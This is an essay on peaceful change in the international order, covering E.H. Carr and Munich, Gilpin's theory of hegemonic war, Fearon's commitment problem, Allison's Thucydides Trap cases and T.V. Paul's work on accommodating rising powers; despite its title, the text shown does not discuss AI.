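# Peaceful change in international relations and shifts in power caused by AI

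## The 1930s: treaty revision, E.H. Carr and Munich

Peaceful change means altering an international order, or who holds what within it, without war. An international order is the set of rules, institutions, borders and ranks that states treat as settled at a given time. In modern history, the victors of a war have usually set the order through treaties that draw frontiers, distribute colonies and reserve council seats for themselves. The treaties then stay the same while the balance of power shifts, for example because one country industrialises faster than its neighbours or develops a weapon that makes a fortified frontier worthless. After a generation or two, some states hold privileges they could no longer win, while others could probably take privileges they lack. War has often closed this gap between power and privilege, and scholars of peaceful change study what else could close it.

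A status quo power wants to keep the existing order, and a revisionist power wants to alter it. Scholars disagree about what counts as "peaceful" change. In the minimalist (or negative) sense, a change is peaceful if it avoids war, whether or not it is just. In the maximalist (or positive) sense, it must also be consensual and just, and lead to lasting peace. In the hardest cases of the 1930s, a frontier moved because a strong neighbour had issued an ultimatum, so the change was peaceful only in the minimalist sense.

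Peaceful change became a subject of research in the 1930s. Later scholars have mostly approached it through realism, which explains relations between states chiefly by power. Kristensen (2019), in *'Peaceful change' in International Relations*, went back to the interwar writings and found a wider debate, in which lawyers, economists and students of diplomacy argued about what peaceful change meant and what could bring it about.

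### Versailles and Article 19

The argument over treaty revision began with the Treaty of Versailles, the settlement that the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany in 1919. Germany lost territory in Europe and all its colonies, owed reparations, and had to accept limits on its armed forces. The first part of the treaty was the Covenant, the founding charter of the League of Nations, so the treaty created the body that would have to consider revising the settlement.

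The Covenant did provide for treaty revision. Under Article 19, as printed in the Office of the Historian's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, the Assembly of all members "may from time to time advise the reconsideration" of treaties that had become "inapplicable", and the consideration of conditions that might endanger peace. The Assembly could only advise, and because Article 5 required the agreement of every member present for most decisions, a state that stood to lose territory could block even that advice. Article 10 bound all members to preserve one another's territorial integrity against external aggression. States could still change a border by mutual agreement, but the League's firmest promise protected existing borders.

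Bolivia was the first to invoke the clause, in 1921, over its treaty with Chile. E.H. Carr, in *Vinte Anos de Crise 1919-1939*, the Brazilian edition of *The Twenty Years' Crisis*, recounts that Bolivia was told the conditions it complained of had existed for years without threatening the peace, so there was no reason to bring them to the League. Carr inferred that Bolivia would have had to be strong enough to threaten Chile with war to set the procedure in motion.

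Carr thought another clause, Article 15, had done more for peaceful change. It dealt with disputes "likely to lead to a rupture" and allowed the League to recommend terms without the consent of the parties. After Japan's army began to occupy Manchuria in September 1931, a League commission under Lord Lytton proposed a substantial reordering of relations between China and Japan, and the Assembly adopted its programme in February 1933. Only Japan voted against, and under the rules its vote did not count. A month later Japan gave notice that it would leave the League. To Carr, the episode showed that force had prompted the offer of change, though the offer was too small to satisfy Japan. Germany gave notice in October 1933 and Italy in December 1937, by which time all three leading revisionist powers had left or were leaving the only institution with a procedure for revision.

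### Three proposals for a mechanism

In 1937 the International Studies Conference, a gathering of scholars under the League's institute for intellectual co-operation, took peaceful change as its theme. Earlier sessions had dealt with collective security, the idea that all members should jointly resist an aggressor. The new theme was in effect the complementary question of what to offer states that might otherwise become aggressors. The conference drew roughly 120 submissions, many of them about things a dissatisfied state might demand or complain of, such as colonies, raw materials, access to markets and the treatment of national minorities.

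Kristensen sorts the mechanisms under debate into political, legal-institutional and communitarian ones. The political mechanism was bargaining among the great powers. Charles Manning, who edited a British volume on peaceful change in 1937, and the American scholar Frederick Dunn, who published his own book on the subject the same year, both leaned towards this approach. Any change in the international order takes something from someone, and the states able to resist it have to be persuaded to agree. Diplomacy can do this without a new institution. Its weakness is that the great powers can most easily agree on concessions to be made by states left out of the talks.

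The lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht went further. He defined peaceful change as states accepting a legal duty to obey changes in the law decreed by a competent international body. Such a body would be an international legislature, and Lauterpacht admitted that the system would be unreal unless it formed part of a full political organisation of mankind. A British group, the New Commonwealth Society, proposed a tribunal that would settle political disputes, including those over treaty revision, according to equity and good conscience.

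Carr spent a chapter criticising these schemes. He relied mainly on a distinction between legal disputes, which concern what a state's existing rights are, and political disputes, in which one side admits what the rights are and wants to change them. Wars come mostly from political disputes, which courts cannot settle because a judge must disregard differences of power between the parties, and a political settlement that ignores those differences will not hold. A court of equity also needs some shared idea of what is equitable, and none existed about the future of Danzig or American rights in the Panama Canal zone. He pointed out that even well-ordered countries do not ask an impartial tribunal to decide on conscription or the nationalisation of mines. This objection to tribunals seems unanswerable to me. It has less force against a legislature, which does take account of power. Carr's only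 objection to a legislature was that the political community needed to sustain one did not exist.

David Mitrany proposed making frontiers matter less instead of moving them. He argued that if international agencies ran transport, trade or health services across borders, people would get much of what they wanted from territory. The idea had a lasting influence on European integration, but in 1937 it offered little to a government that wanted the land itself or wanted to be seen taking it.

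### Carr's chapter on peaceful change

Edward Hallett Carr (1892–1982) spent twenty years in the British Foreign Office and served in the British delegation at the 1919 peace conference before he became a professor of international politics at Aberystwyth in 1936. *The Twenty Years' Crisis* came out in September 1939, just after war broke out. In it, Carr criticized as utopian the liberal thought that had grown up around the League.

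Carr charged that the satisfied states had mistaken their own interest for everyone's. The principles they treated as universal (collective security, disarmament, free trade, the claim that peace anywhere is the concern of all) served whoever already held the territory and the markets. Wilson (2009), in *E.H. Carr's The Twenty Years' Crisis*, describes the argument as indebted to Marx because it treated international morality as the ideology of a privileged class, whose believers were mostly unaware that it worked this way. Their sincerity made them harder to bargain with, because a government that mistakes its own advantage for the moral law will see any demand for revision as a crime.

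The chapter on peaceful change, reprinted as Carr's *Peaceful Change* (2016), starts from Edmund Burke's remark that a state with no means of change has no means of preserving itself. Carr concluded that if some changes are necessary, the moral difference between wars of aggression and wars of defence breaks down. The American colonists of 1776 attacked the status quo by force and the British defended it by force, but few people think this put the colonists in the wrong. The moral judgement depends on the nature of the change. War is still an evil, so the problem is to make necessary changes without it.

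Legislation is the obvious means of peaceful change within a country. Carr set it aside for international politics, for the reason he gave against Lauterpacht, and looked for a domestic conflict that people had learned to manage without a legislature, which he found in industrial relations. Employers and workers had long faced each other much as satisfied and dissatisfied states do. The employers appealed to law and order, the workers used or threatened force, and each side insisted on judging its own case.

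In the early industrial period governments suppressed workers' organisations, in Britain until 1825 and in Russia until 1905. Workers then won the right to strike, and through the later nineteenth century they improved their position by strikes and negotiations. Employers gave ground, from a sense of justice or fear of something worse, to avoid a trial of strength. After repeated disputes both sides came to prefer conciliation and arbitration, and in many countries something like a regular system grew up. Workers kept the right to strike but needed it less and less.

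Carr hoped that states might follow the same path. Once dissatisfied powers found they could get redress by negotiating, at first no doubt while making threats, they might get into the habit of negotiating and threaten less. He did not claim to know that the analogy held, and said that only experience could decide.

The threat of force is essential to this account. Carr reasoned that a head of government, like a union leader or a company director, is a trustee for other people's interests and cannot easily give them away just because the other side has a good case. He can do so if he can tell his own people that he had no choice. In March 1938 Poland mobilised an army and demanded that Lithuania reopen their common frontier, which Lithuania had closed in 1920 when Poland took Vilna. The closure probably did Lithuania no good, but no Lithuanian leader could have ended it voluntarily and kept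 his standing at home. Faced with the ultimatum, Lithuania reopened the frontier at once. Carr's larger example was the Congress of Berlin of 1878, which took back much of what Russia had just won for Bulgaria from the Ottoman Empire, under an unspoken threat of war from Britain and Austria-Hungary.

Some denied that changes made under threat were peaceful. Carr replied that they could define words as they liked, but their definition would also rule out legislation and court judgments, since both rest on coercion. This is only half right, because a court coerces under rules that bind both parties and that neither wrote for that dispute. Carr himself noted that relations between states lack a legislature to offer another route to change and a government that holds some sort of balance between the sides.

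Carr thought peaceful change would be worth having even if it were only a mechanical substitute for war, with the same winners and less harm. But he also held that a settlement resting only on power would not last. Employers and workers can bargain because they share some notion of a reasonable wage, and because each is sometimes willing to give up a little. Carr thought the real obstacle to peaceful change between nations was the weakness of this common feeling.

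Carr illustrated his argument with two cases. The Anglo-Irish Treaty of 1921 was a plain surrender to force, since Britain made it with the leaders of a successful revolt. It still turned out far better than most people had predicted, which Carr attributed to a shared standard of fairness between the two countries and to sacrifices on both sides, particularly the stronger. The second case was Germany. For about fifteen years after 1918, many people in Britain as well as Germany agreed that parts of the Versailles treaty were unjust, but Germany was too weak to make anyone act on this. By the time it had recovered its strength, its government had stopped taking the moral argument seriously. The other powers then let it rearm, reoccupy the Rhineland and annex Austria, partly because they thought these changes reasonable. But they officially protested each change, so it looked as if they had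 given way only from weakness, and relations between the two sides grew worse as the old injustices were removed.

### Munich

By 1938 the policy of giving a dissatisfied state some of what it wanted in order to avoid war was called appeasement. Its major test came that summer, when Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia. On 29 September Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Hitler, Mussolini and the French premier Édouard Daladier at Munich. According to EBSCO's account, neither Czechoslovakia nor its Soviet ally was represented. The four leaders agreed to transfer the Sudetenland to Germany. What remained of Czechoslovakia would receive an international guarantee once it had also met Polish and Hungarian demands.

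Chamberlain had understandable reasons for accepting the Munich Agreement. *What's the context 30 September 1938 the Munich Agreement* (2013), a post on the British government's history blog, notes that the Dominions did not think Czechoslovakia worth a European war and that the League offered disapproval but no practical help. The Foreign Office had no real hope that Hitler would settle for peace, but very few people were ready to say that Britain should fight for the Sudetenland.

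In the 1939 edition of his book, Carr described the negotiations that led to the Munich Agreement as the nearest that recent diplomacy had come to settling a major issue by peaceful change. His theory required both power and a moral standard. Germany's strength provided the first, and the deciding governments accepted the principle of national self-determination as the second. He also argued that if the power relations of Europe in 1938 made Czechoslovakia's losses inevitable, it was better for them to come through negotiation than through war.

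Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939, before the book appeared. In the second edition, of 1946, Carr cut his praise of Munich. He still argued for the conference table over the battlefield, but his example was now Bulgaria and the Congress of Berlin. He kept Munich as one of several changes made under threat, along with a remark by Edvard Beneš, the Czechoslovak statesman, that anyone who wanted to revise his country's frontiers would have to bring an army. Carr wrote in the new preface that he had left the work substantially as he had completed it in 1939. Fox (1985), in *E. H. Carr and political realism*, calls this "somewhat disingenuous", since the cuts were few and small but "not unimportant". I would put it more strongly, because Carr removed the one contemporary case in which he had said the theory was working.

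### The case against appeasement

Critics in the 1930s already doubted that the revisionist states needed what they were asking for. The economist Lionel Robbins, writing in Manning's volume, argued that who governs a territory matters little to outsiders so long as trade with it is open. If the problem had been a shortage of raw materials, lower tariffs would have been an easier solution than new borders. The governments' own language also suggested that they wanted status more than resources. When Germany left the disarmament conference in 1933, it cited the denial of its claim to "equality of rights". Italian writers called their country a proletarian nation, and German ones had demanded a place in the sun. Carr quoted such phrases himself, and observed that the struggle for equality between nations had become indistinguishable from a struggle for predominance. He did not apply this observation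 in his chapter on peaceful change, where it seriously weakens his argument. A demand for status, unlike one for ore or farmland, is not for a definite amount, and a concession may only confirm that threats bring status.

The concessions also came too late. They might have won goodwill from the German republic of the 1920s, but they went to Hitler after he had shown that he would act without permission. Carr makes the same complaint in his account of Germany, so he and the opponents of appeasement were closer on this point than either side liked to think. They differed over what to do once the right moment had passed. Winston Churchill denounced the Munich Agreement at the time, and the National WWII Museum's *Appeasement and 'Peace for Our Time'* records that Hitler dismissed the joint pledge of peace Chamberlain brought home as "of no significance whatsoever".

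Britain and France kept the peace in 1938 by giving Germany land that belonged to Czechoslovakia, a weaker state. The League's practice also favoured strong states. In 1932 Finland complained to the League's Council about Finnish ships that Britain had seized during the First World War. Britain answered, among other things, that the dispute was not likely to lead to a rupture and so was not the Council's business. In the same year Britain took its own dispute with Persia over oil to the Council, under the article that covered disputes likely to lead to a rupture. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga protested that it was extremely dangerous to hear irascible states and refuse to hear calm ones. Carr corrected him, saying that Finland's trouble was that it was weak. Carr was right, and this makes Madariaga's worry more serious, because a procedure open only to states that can threaten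 war gives every aggrieved state a reason to acquire the means to do so.

Carr's analogy with industrial relations has a gap at the same place. A union seeks better terms from a firm where its members expect to keep working, which limits what it will demand and how much damage it will do. Hitler was not seeking better terms within the European order. Carr's theory does not help a statesman tell a revisionist with limited aims from one without them, and in 1938 that distinction was crucial. Carr also misjudged power, the subject on which he claimed to be hard-headed. Fox points out that the outcome looked inevitable only if one counted European strength alone, which made sense only if Germany could win a short war. In a long war, the resources of the rest of the world would be used too, as they were.

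Wilson grants most of this. The book's chief recommendation was appeasement, which at least some governments had abandoned towards Germany before it was published, and Carr's forecasts for the post-war world were little better. Wilson thinks the lasting part is the critique of universal principles, the habit of asking whose interest lies behind an appeal to peace, order or law. I agree, and would add two of Carr's points from the chapter on change. First, he argues that defending the status quo cannot succeed for long, because it lets the mismatch between power and privilege grow. Hitler's bad faith did not make the Versailles settlement sustainable. Second, he requires a settlement to reflect both power and a shared sense of what is reasonable. Carr thought Munich had done so. But the four governments at the table had applied their shared standard to a fifth, Czechoslovakia, and one of the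 four, Germany, did not intend to keep to it. Munich should therefore have failed Carr's own test, and anyone who took the need for a shared standard as seriously as the need to reflect power could have said so in 1938.

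## The Cold War and its end: Robert Gilpin on war and change

After 1945 scholars largely stopped studying peaceful change. The Munich agreement had so discredited concessions that people came to think appeasement was wrong under any circumstances. With Europe divided into an American and a Soviet bloc, few frontiers could move without a confrontation with a superpower. Nuclear weapons made it urgent to prevent a third world war, so researchers turned to deterrence, alliances and crisis management, which are mostly ways to preserve an existing order.

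Robert Gilpin (1930–2018), a political scientist at Princeton, returned to Carr's question in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). He wrote the book when American power seemed to be slipping and Soviet power growing. He thought his discipline had neglected how orders change, partly because social scientists prefer stability and partly because studying change leads straight to the subject of war. He concluded that orders had changed mainly through war.

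### How an order comes apart

Gilpin borrowed his method from economics. He assumed that states build an international order to serve their interests, that the strongest states shape it most, and that all of them act as if they were weighing costs against benefits. The theory rests on five propositions:

1. An order is stable as long as no state expects to profit from trying to change it.
2. A state will try to change the order if it expects to gain more than the attempt costs.
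3. It will keep expanding, by territorial, political or economic means, until one more step would cost at least as much as it brings in.
4. Once expansion stops, the cost of holding the position tends to grow faster than the means of paying for it.
5. If nobody corrects the resulting imbalance, the order will change, and the new one will reflect the new distribution of power.

Differences in growth rates between states usually upset a stable order. The leader's advantage often lies in its technology or organisation, and other states copy both. Latecomers can adopt proven methods without paying to develop them. The centre of innovation also moves. Britain led in steam, iron and textiles, Germany rose with steel, electricity and chemicals, and the United States with cars, electronics and petrochemicals. In Gilpin's view, a leader can slow the spread of the techniques behind its power but cannot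 stop it.

Meanwhile the leader's position becomes more expensive. It pays for armies, foreign aid and the defence of allies, who contribute little because they know the leader will defend the order in its own interest. At home, growth slows and people expect to consume more. Defence, consumption and investment then compete for the same income, and a government that protects two of them has too little left for the third. The Dutch Republic had this problem in the seventeenth century. Taxes to pay for its fleets and armies raised the price of food, workers demanded higher wages, and Dutch goods lost their markets to English ones.

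This part of the theory is uneven. Gilpin counted the corrupting effect of affluence among the causes of decline, but that effect is hard to measure, and conservatives have long complained about it. He also conceded that countries had spent a smaller share of national income on military power in modern times than before. His argument about the spread of technology is stronger because it does not require the leading society to decay.

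The order, however, still reflects the last settlement. Gilpin called this gap between power and privilege disequilibrium. He thought that states could correct it peacefully but that through most of history they had done so by hegemonic war, a general war among the great powers that decides who will lead the order and set its rules. Such a war draws in nearly every state, and the combatants put few limits on the means they use. A small quarrel can start one when opportunities to expand elsewhere have run out and one side believes its position will worsen with time.

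*The Theory of Hegemonic War* (Gilpin, 1988) traced the idea to Thucydides, the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athenian power and the alarm it caused in Sparta. Some historians think Athens had already passed its peak when the war began in 431 BC. Gilpin replied that this hardly matters, because the Spartans believed Athens was still growing and they only had to decide when to fight.

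### Three kinds of change

Gilpin distinguished three types of change by what they alter. Systems change, the deepest, replaces the units of the system, as when nation-states took over from the feudal order of medieval Europe. Systemic change keeps the units but alters which of them lead and on what terms, as when the United States succeeded Britain as the leading power. Interaction change affects only how states deal with one another, for example through new alliances or trade rules. An event can involve more than one type. German unification in 1871 altered dealings among the European powers, changed who led central Europe, and abolished the old system of separate German states.

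The classification matters because less fundamental changes are much easier to make peacefully. In the 1970s the oil-exporting countries took control of the world petroleum market from Western companies, which Gilpin considered the greatest forced redistribution of wealth in history. The United States tolerated this, partly because two of the leading exporters, Iran and Saudi Arabia, were its allies and did not challenge its leadership. But Gilpin found no case in which a dominant power had willingly handed leadership to a rising one to avoid war.

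The international order also changed hands through war when the United States replaced Britain, although this case looks like an exception because the two did not fight each other. Britain's concessions before 1914 gave the United States primacy in the Caribbean, not in the world. The United States took over the leading role only after two world wars, in which it fought on Britain's side, had exhausted Britain.

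### What a declining leader can do

A leading state whose commitments have outgrown its means can seek more resources by raising taxes, extracting more from its dependants or reforming its economy. Reform is the best of these options but also the hardest, because the people who would lose from it tend to be powerful. Revolutionary France managed this kind of renewal when it replaced a small professional army with mass conscription.

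Otherwise the leader has to cut its costs. It can attack the challenger while it still has the advantage, as Sparta did. It can expand to a frontier that is cheaper to defend, as Rome tried to do, though this risks adding more commitments. Or it can retrench, reducing its commitments to what it can afford. It might leave exposed positions, share the burden with friendlier powers, or make concessions to the challenger.

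Gilpin thought concession the most difficult of these policies and regretted that Munich had discredited it altogether. Concession is dangerous because it advertises weakness. Allies start looking for a better protector and rivals press harder, so leaders put off concessions until they have to concede under threat, when doing so damages them more.

Britain retrenched with some success before the First World War. In the 1890s it settled a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana on terms that suited the United States. It made an alliance with Japan in 1902 and settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. These agreements freed it to concentrate on Germany, whose new battle fleet threatened British control of the seas. Britain reached no such settlement with Germany. According to Gilpin, neither government could compromise over naval power because each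 feared putting its security in the other's hands.

### Why states fight when a deal would cost less

That fear needs explaining, because a war over naval supremacy was bound to harm both countries more than an agreed ratio of battleships would have. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from this puzzle. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement it produces. An explanation of a war therefore has to show both why a government thought the war worth its losses and why the two sides failed to find a less destructive bargain.

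One obstacle is that governments know things about their own strength that they cannot credibly reveal. In 1904 Japan's leaders knew better than Russia's how well the Japanese army would fight. Russia had no reason to believe them if they said it would fight well, and revealing their plans would have made winning harder. Some stakes may also be impossible to divide, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. James Fearon doubted that indivisible stakes explain many wars, and Powell (2006) argued that such cases are really commitment problems.

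A commitment problem occurs when a deal fails because a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep the terms later. This idea fills a gap in Gilpin's theory, because uneven growth alone does not explain war. While the rising state is still weak, it wants to avoid being attacked, so it has every reason to offer the leader generous terms for both the present and the future. But no authority above the two states can make it keep its promises about the future.

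A numerical example shows when this prevents a peaceful settlement. Suppose two states dispute a prize, such as a province's revenue, that yields 100 a year for two years. A war now would settle who gets it in both years and would cost each side 10. The leading state would win with 70% probability, so war is worth 130 to it (70% of 200, minus 10) and 50 to the rising state (30% of 200, minus 10). Together they would get 180 from war and 200 from peace, so in principle they could share the 20 gained by avoiding war.

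Suppose the leader's odds will fall to 40% next year. A war then over the remaining 100 would be worth 50 to the rising state (60% of 100, minus 10), so it would concede up to 50 to avoid one. It can also let the leader have all of this year's 100. Peace is then worth up to 150 to the leader, more than the 130 it expects from war, so there is a deal that both states would prefer to war.

Now suppose the leader's odds of winning will fall to 10% next year. A war then would be worth 80 to the rising state, so it would concede at most 20. Even if the leader takes all of this year's prize, peace is worth at most 120 to it, which is less than it expects from fighting now. The leader therefore fights, though war wastes 20 and both states would have preferred a deal that gave the leader 100 this year and 40 next year. The rising state might promise this sincerely, but next year it could get 80 by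 fighting and would have no reason to settle for 60.

The leader in this example goes to war because of the terms it would have to accept in a later peace, not because it expects an attack. With these numbers, bargaining breaks down only if its chance of winning next year falls below 20%, so only a sudden decline leads to war. The rising state could also prevent war by immediately handing over something worth more than 10 that it could not take back. In Fearon's more general model, the rising state can make new demands in an endless series of periods, but the difficulty is the same.

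Fearon thought preventive motives were common in practice. He cited the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who judged that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

### Allison's sixteen cases

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, made the best-known attempt to count how often such shifts end in war. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, which his project compiled, lists sixteen cases from the past five hundred years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve of them ended in war. Allison used the list in his book about the United States and China. The Belfer Center's *Destined for War* page says his purpose was to prevent a war between them, not to predict one.

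The earliest peaceful case fits Fearon's argument well. When Columbus's voyage of 1492 made Spain a rival to Portugal overseas, the two came close to war. Pope Alexander VI drew a line through the Atlantic to divide their claims, but Portugal rejected it. In 1494 the two agreed on a line further west in the Treaty of Tordesillas, and they kept to it even after it became clear that Spain had the better half of the Americas. Neither crown could easily afford a war, and both feared excommunication, so the pope supplied some of the outside enforcement that states normally lack.

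The total of twelve out of sixteen is much less informative. In *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, Hanania objects to unclear definitions, omitted variables and selection bias. The definitions are certainly loose. The Habsburgs appear as a rising power against France and, in the same century, as the ruling power against the Ottomans. Sweden qualifies as a challenger because the contest is limited to northern Europe. Portugal and the Dutch Republic both count as ruling powers, although Gilpin declined to put either in the same class as Britain and the United States.

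Omitted variables are a problem because many of these states had other reasons to fight, such as religion in the Thirty Years' War or rival claims to Milan and Burgundy in the wars between France and the Habsburgs. If historians remember rivalries mainly because they led to war, the list is less likely to include rivalries that faded away, which would create selection bias. The 75% figure also lacks a baseline for comparison, since European great powers fought each other for much of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries regardless of who was rising. Allison anticipated the objection that sixteen cases are too few for statistics. The count also does not separate fast shifts in power from slow ones, the distinction that matters in Fearon's argument.

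### The end of the Cold War

Allison counts the Cold War among his four peaceful cases. It was a harder test for Gilpin's theory, because he wrote his book with that conflict in mind. He cast the United States as the declining leader, with high inflation, heavy taxes and a weak balance of payments, and the Soviet Union as the rising challenger. Even so, his epilogue was cautiously hopeful. Nuclear deterrence held, most of the world had not lined up behind either bloc, and each superpower's ideology promised it eventual victory, so neither felt it had to fight before it was too late.

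As it turned out, the Soviet challenger declined. In 1989 the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev did not send troops to save them. Germany united in 1990 and stayed in NATO, the American-led alliance. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. In Gilpin's terms, the shift from two leading powers to one was a systemic change, and it happened without a war between great powers.

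In *Gilpin approaches War and Change*, Kirshner (2014) uses "the machine" to refer to Gilpin's structural argument that uneven growth leads to war. He concludes that "the machine expected hegemonic war, and the machine was wrong." He thinks Gilpin generalised from the American anxieties of the late 1970s, and that the book's hopeful epilogue contradicts the earlier chapters. He still admires the book for its other insights.

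Kirshner is a little unfair when he quotes Gilpin's words "it has always been thus and always will be" as an example of determinism. Gilpin's sentence goes on to allow that people might instead destroy themselves or learn "to develop an effective mechanism of peaceful change". Gilpin also admitted in his 1988 article that the theory could not predict when a hegemonic war would come or who would start it. That admission protects him from the charge of a failed forecast, but a theory this flexible is hard to refute with any evidence.

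The end of the Cold War did test the theory, although a defender could argue otherwise because the Soviet Union never overtook the United States. The theory is just as much about declining powers, and by the late 1980s the Soviet Union was one. Gilpin had recognised its weaknesses in 1981: a sluggish economy, restless nationalities and growing neighbours. He thought such pressures could provoke "powerful defensive reactions" from its rulers. Instead they gave up their outer positions without a war, which he had thought declining powers seldom do.

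The usual reply is that nuclear weapons had changed the costs of war. In the worked example, if war costs each side 20 instead of 10, a war now is worth 120 to the leader. Even if the leader's odds of winning will fall to 10%, the rising state would concede up to 30 next year, so peace is worth up to 130 to the leader, which allows a deal that was impossible before. A nuclear war would cost far more than any prize is worth, so there is room for a bargain after almost any shift in power.

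Gilpin accepted part of this reply. He agreed that nuclear weapons had made avoiding total war a central aim of policy, but he doubted that they had made it impossible. He argued that leaders can lose control of a small conflict, and that the great wars of the past had surprised the people who started them. The superpowers went forty-odd years without fighting a war against each other, which is evidence against his pessimism, but it comes from a single rivalry.

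The reply also explains the absence of war better than it explains the change. Gilpin cited Kenneth Waltz, a fellow realist, who held that nuclear weapons made force more useful for upholding the status quo and less useful for altering it. He also discussed Henry Kissinger's worry that diplomats would feel less pressure to compromise once deadlock no longer risked war. On this reasoning, the division of Europe should have lasted. Nuclear weapons did make the Soviet retreat safer, since a state with thousands of warheads could give up its allies without inviting an invasion. But the Soviet Union already had a large arsenal in 1968, when it sent tanks into Czechoslovakia to keep control of an ally.

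## From the 1990s to the rise of China: T.V. Paul and the accommodation of rising powers

After the Soviet Union dissolved, the United States had no rival of its own size, and for some years the question of how it would share or give up its leadership seemed unnecessary. China's growth made the question relevant again. In 1960 the United States produced about 40% of the world's output and China 4%. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) puts the shares at 26.5% and 16.6% by 2024, and reports that China's economy had been larger since 2017 when adjusted for price differences between the countries. The United States still spent about three times as much as China on its armed forces. By Gilpin's reasoning, a country whose wealth outgrows its rank will press for a new international order.

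T.V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, did much to turn this worry into a research programme. *Accommodating Rising Powers*, a volume he edited in 2016, opens with the events of 2014, when Russia seized territory in Ukraine and China pressed its claims in the East and South China Seas. In the first chapter, *The accommodation of rising powers in world politics*, Paul complained that theories of international relations explain why shifts in power lead to war but give statesmen little help in avoiding it. He argued that established and rising powers can reduce the danger if their strategies fit together. In *Recasting statecraft*, his presidential address to the International Studies Association, Paul (2017) discussed strategies of peaceful change, including non-Western ones such as India's non-alignment and China's policy of "peaceful rise".

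Paul and four colleagues then edited *The Oxford Handbook of Peaceful Change in International Relations* (2021, though some catalogues date it to 2020). Its 41 chapters cover the history of the idea, the main theories, the sources of change, the policies of particular powers and the world's regions. The contributors come from rival schools, and the book uses a range of definitions, from minimalist to maximalist, instead of a single one. The minimalist definition covers changes made "without violence or coercive use of force", and the maximalist one adds prosperity to peace and justice. Paul, Wivel and He (2025), in *How International Organizations Promote or Detract from Peaceful Change*, add a middle level, at which states settle their problems through regular procedures. They think most of today's disputes about change belong there.

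The range allows comparison of very different cases. The Southeast Asian states in the regional association ASEAN have achieved a minimalist peace. France and Germany went much further when they pooled their coal and steel industries after 1945 to make another war between them materially impossible. But the wording at the minimalist end leaves unclear whether a threat counts as a coercive use of force. If it does, Munich and most of Carr's other examples fall outside the range. If it does not, the range includes changes that the losers would hardly call peaceful. Paul and his colleagues need the looser reading, because their favourite example of success, Britain's acceptance of American power, involved a good deal of pressure.

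### Status and a voice

Accommodation means giving a rising power status, influence or a share in rule-making that matches its strength. In Paul's account, both sides have to adapt and the rising power has to be content with what it gets, but they need not become friends. Accommodation can also be partial. Britain accommodated the United States fully, while the Soviet Union was accommodated only partly, since it got a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council after 1945 but stayed outside the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Germany after the First World War and communist China until the early 1970s got almost nothing.

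Murray (2019) argues that power transitions are mainly social rather than material. If she is right, an established power can sometimes satisfy a rising one without giving up much, because recognition is a smaller concession than territory. India, for example, was a large democracy that resented American sanctions over its nuclear programme and thought it deserved better. Under an agreement announced in 2005 and completed in 2008, the United States opened civilian nuclear trade to India, although India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *Global Peaceful Change and Accommodation of Rising Powers*, Paul counts this as a success because it freed India from sanctions and gave it the standing it wanted.

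Granting a rising power a sphere of influence requires greater sacrifices, mostly from other countries. If the United States accepted China's claim to most of the South China Sea, the Philippines, Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei would lose waters that the law of the sea gives them. Paul thinks great powers can no longer dispose of weaker states as they once did. Even in 1935, a public outcry forced the British foreign secretary to resign after a French newspaper revealed that Britain and France were ready to give Mussolini a third of Ethiopia in return for an alliance against Hitler. Paul suggests joint exploration of the South China Sea under international authority.

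Paul also insists that accommodation is different from appeasement, which in his view usually happens when the state making demands does not stop where it was supposed to. Chamberlain could not have used this distinction in September 1938, because it depends on what the other side does next. The distinction therefore does not solve the problem Carr left open, which is how to tell in time whether a revisionist state has limited aims.

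### Soft balancing

Soft balancing restrains a strong state through institutions, diplomacy and economic measures instead of arms and military alliances. Wivel and Paul explain in *Soft Balancing, Institutions, and Peaceful Change* that it works by denying legitimacy to the strong state's actions. A great power gets its way more easily when other states accept its conduct as rightful. They can withhold that acceptance through votes, joint declarations and sanctions, and a small state runs less risk of retaliation if it acts through an institution.

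Wivel and Paul name three conditions for success. The institution must include a broad range of states, its members must be committed to the policy, and they must recognise the target's status and leave its regime in place. Wivel and Paul draw these conditions from the Concert of Europe and the League of Nations. The Concert, formed by the five great powers after the Napoleonic Wars, admitted defeated France, required all members to consent to territorial changes and avoided humiliating any of them. It prevented war among them for almost four decades. The League excluded Germany until 1926, the United States never joined, and the leading members disagreed about the League's purpose.

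The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran met all three conditions. The five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union negotiated it with Iran, it set a timetable for limits on Iran's nuclear program and the lifting of sanctions, and it treated the Iranian government as a legitimate partner. The withdrawal of one powerful member, the United States, in 2018 was enough to undo it. The two countries attacked each other's forces in January 2020, and Iran abandoned the deal.

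Soft balancing has often failed outright. In 2003 France, Germany, Russia and China denied the United States the Security Council's approval for invading Iraq, but the United States invaded anyway. League of Nations sanctions did not stop Italy in Ethiopia, and Wivel and Paul think they encouraged Italian nationalists who wanted war. Soft balancing may also be of limited use for bringing about change, because restraining a strong state mostly protects existing arrangements. The sanctions on Iran brought change because they came with an offer. The Concert of Europe had no way to make such an offer to a newcomer, so it could not cope with the rise of Germany after 1871.

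### Economic incentives

A state can also attach conditions to trade, loans or aid, or threaten to withhold them. E-IR's *Realism and Peaceful Change*, a chapter by Anders Wivel, gives several cases. After 1945 the United States gave Western European countries aid on the condition that they cooperate with one another, which helped it lead the region without conquering it. After the 2008 financial crisis Germany demanded austerity from Greece, which would otherwise have had to leave the euro. Greece complied, though few Greeks would have considered this a free choice. Russia had less success with Ukraine. In late 2013 it offered cheap energy and a $15 billion loan if Ukraine would give up closer ties with the European Union. Ukraine's president accepted, protesters drove him from office, and Russia annexed Crimea.

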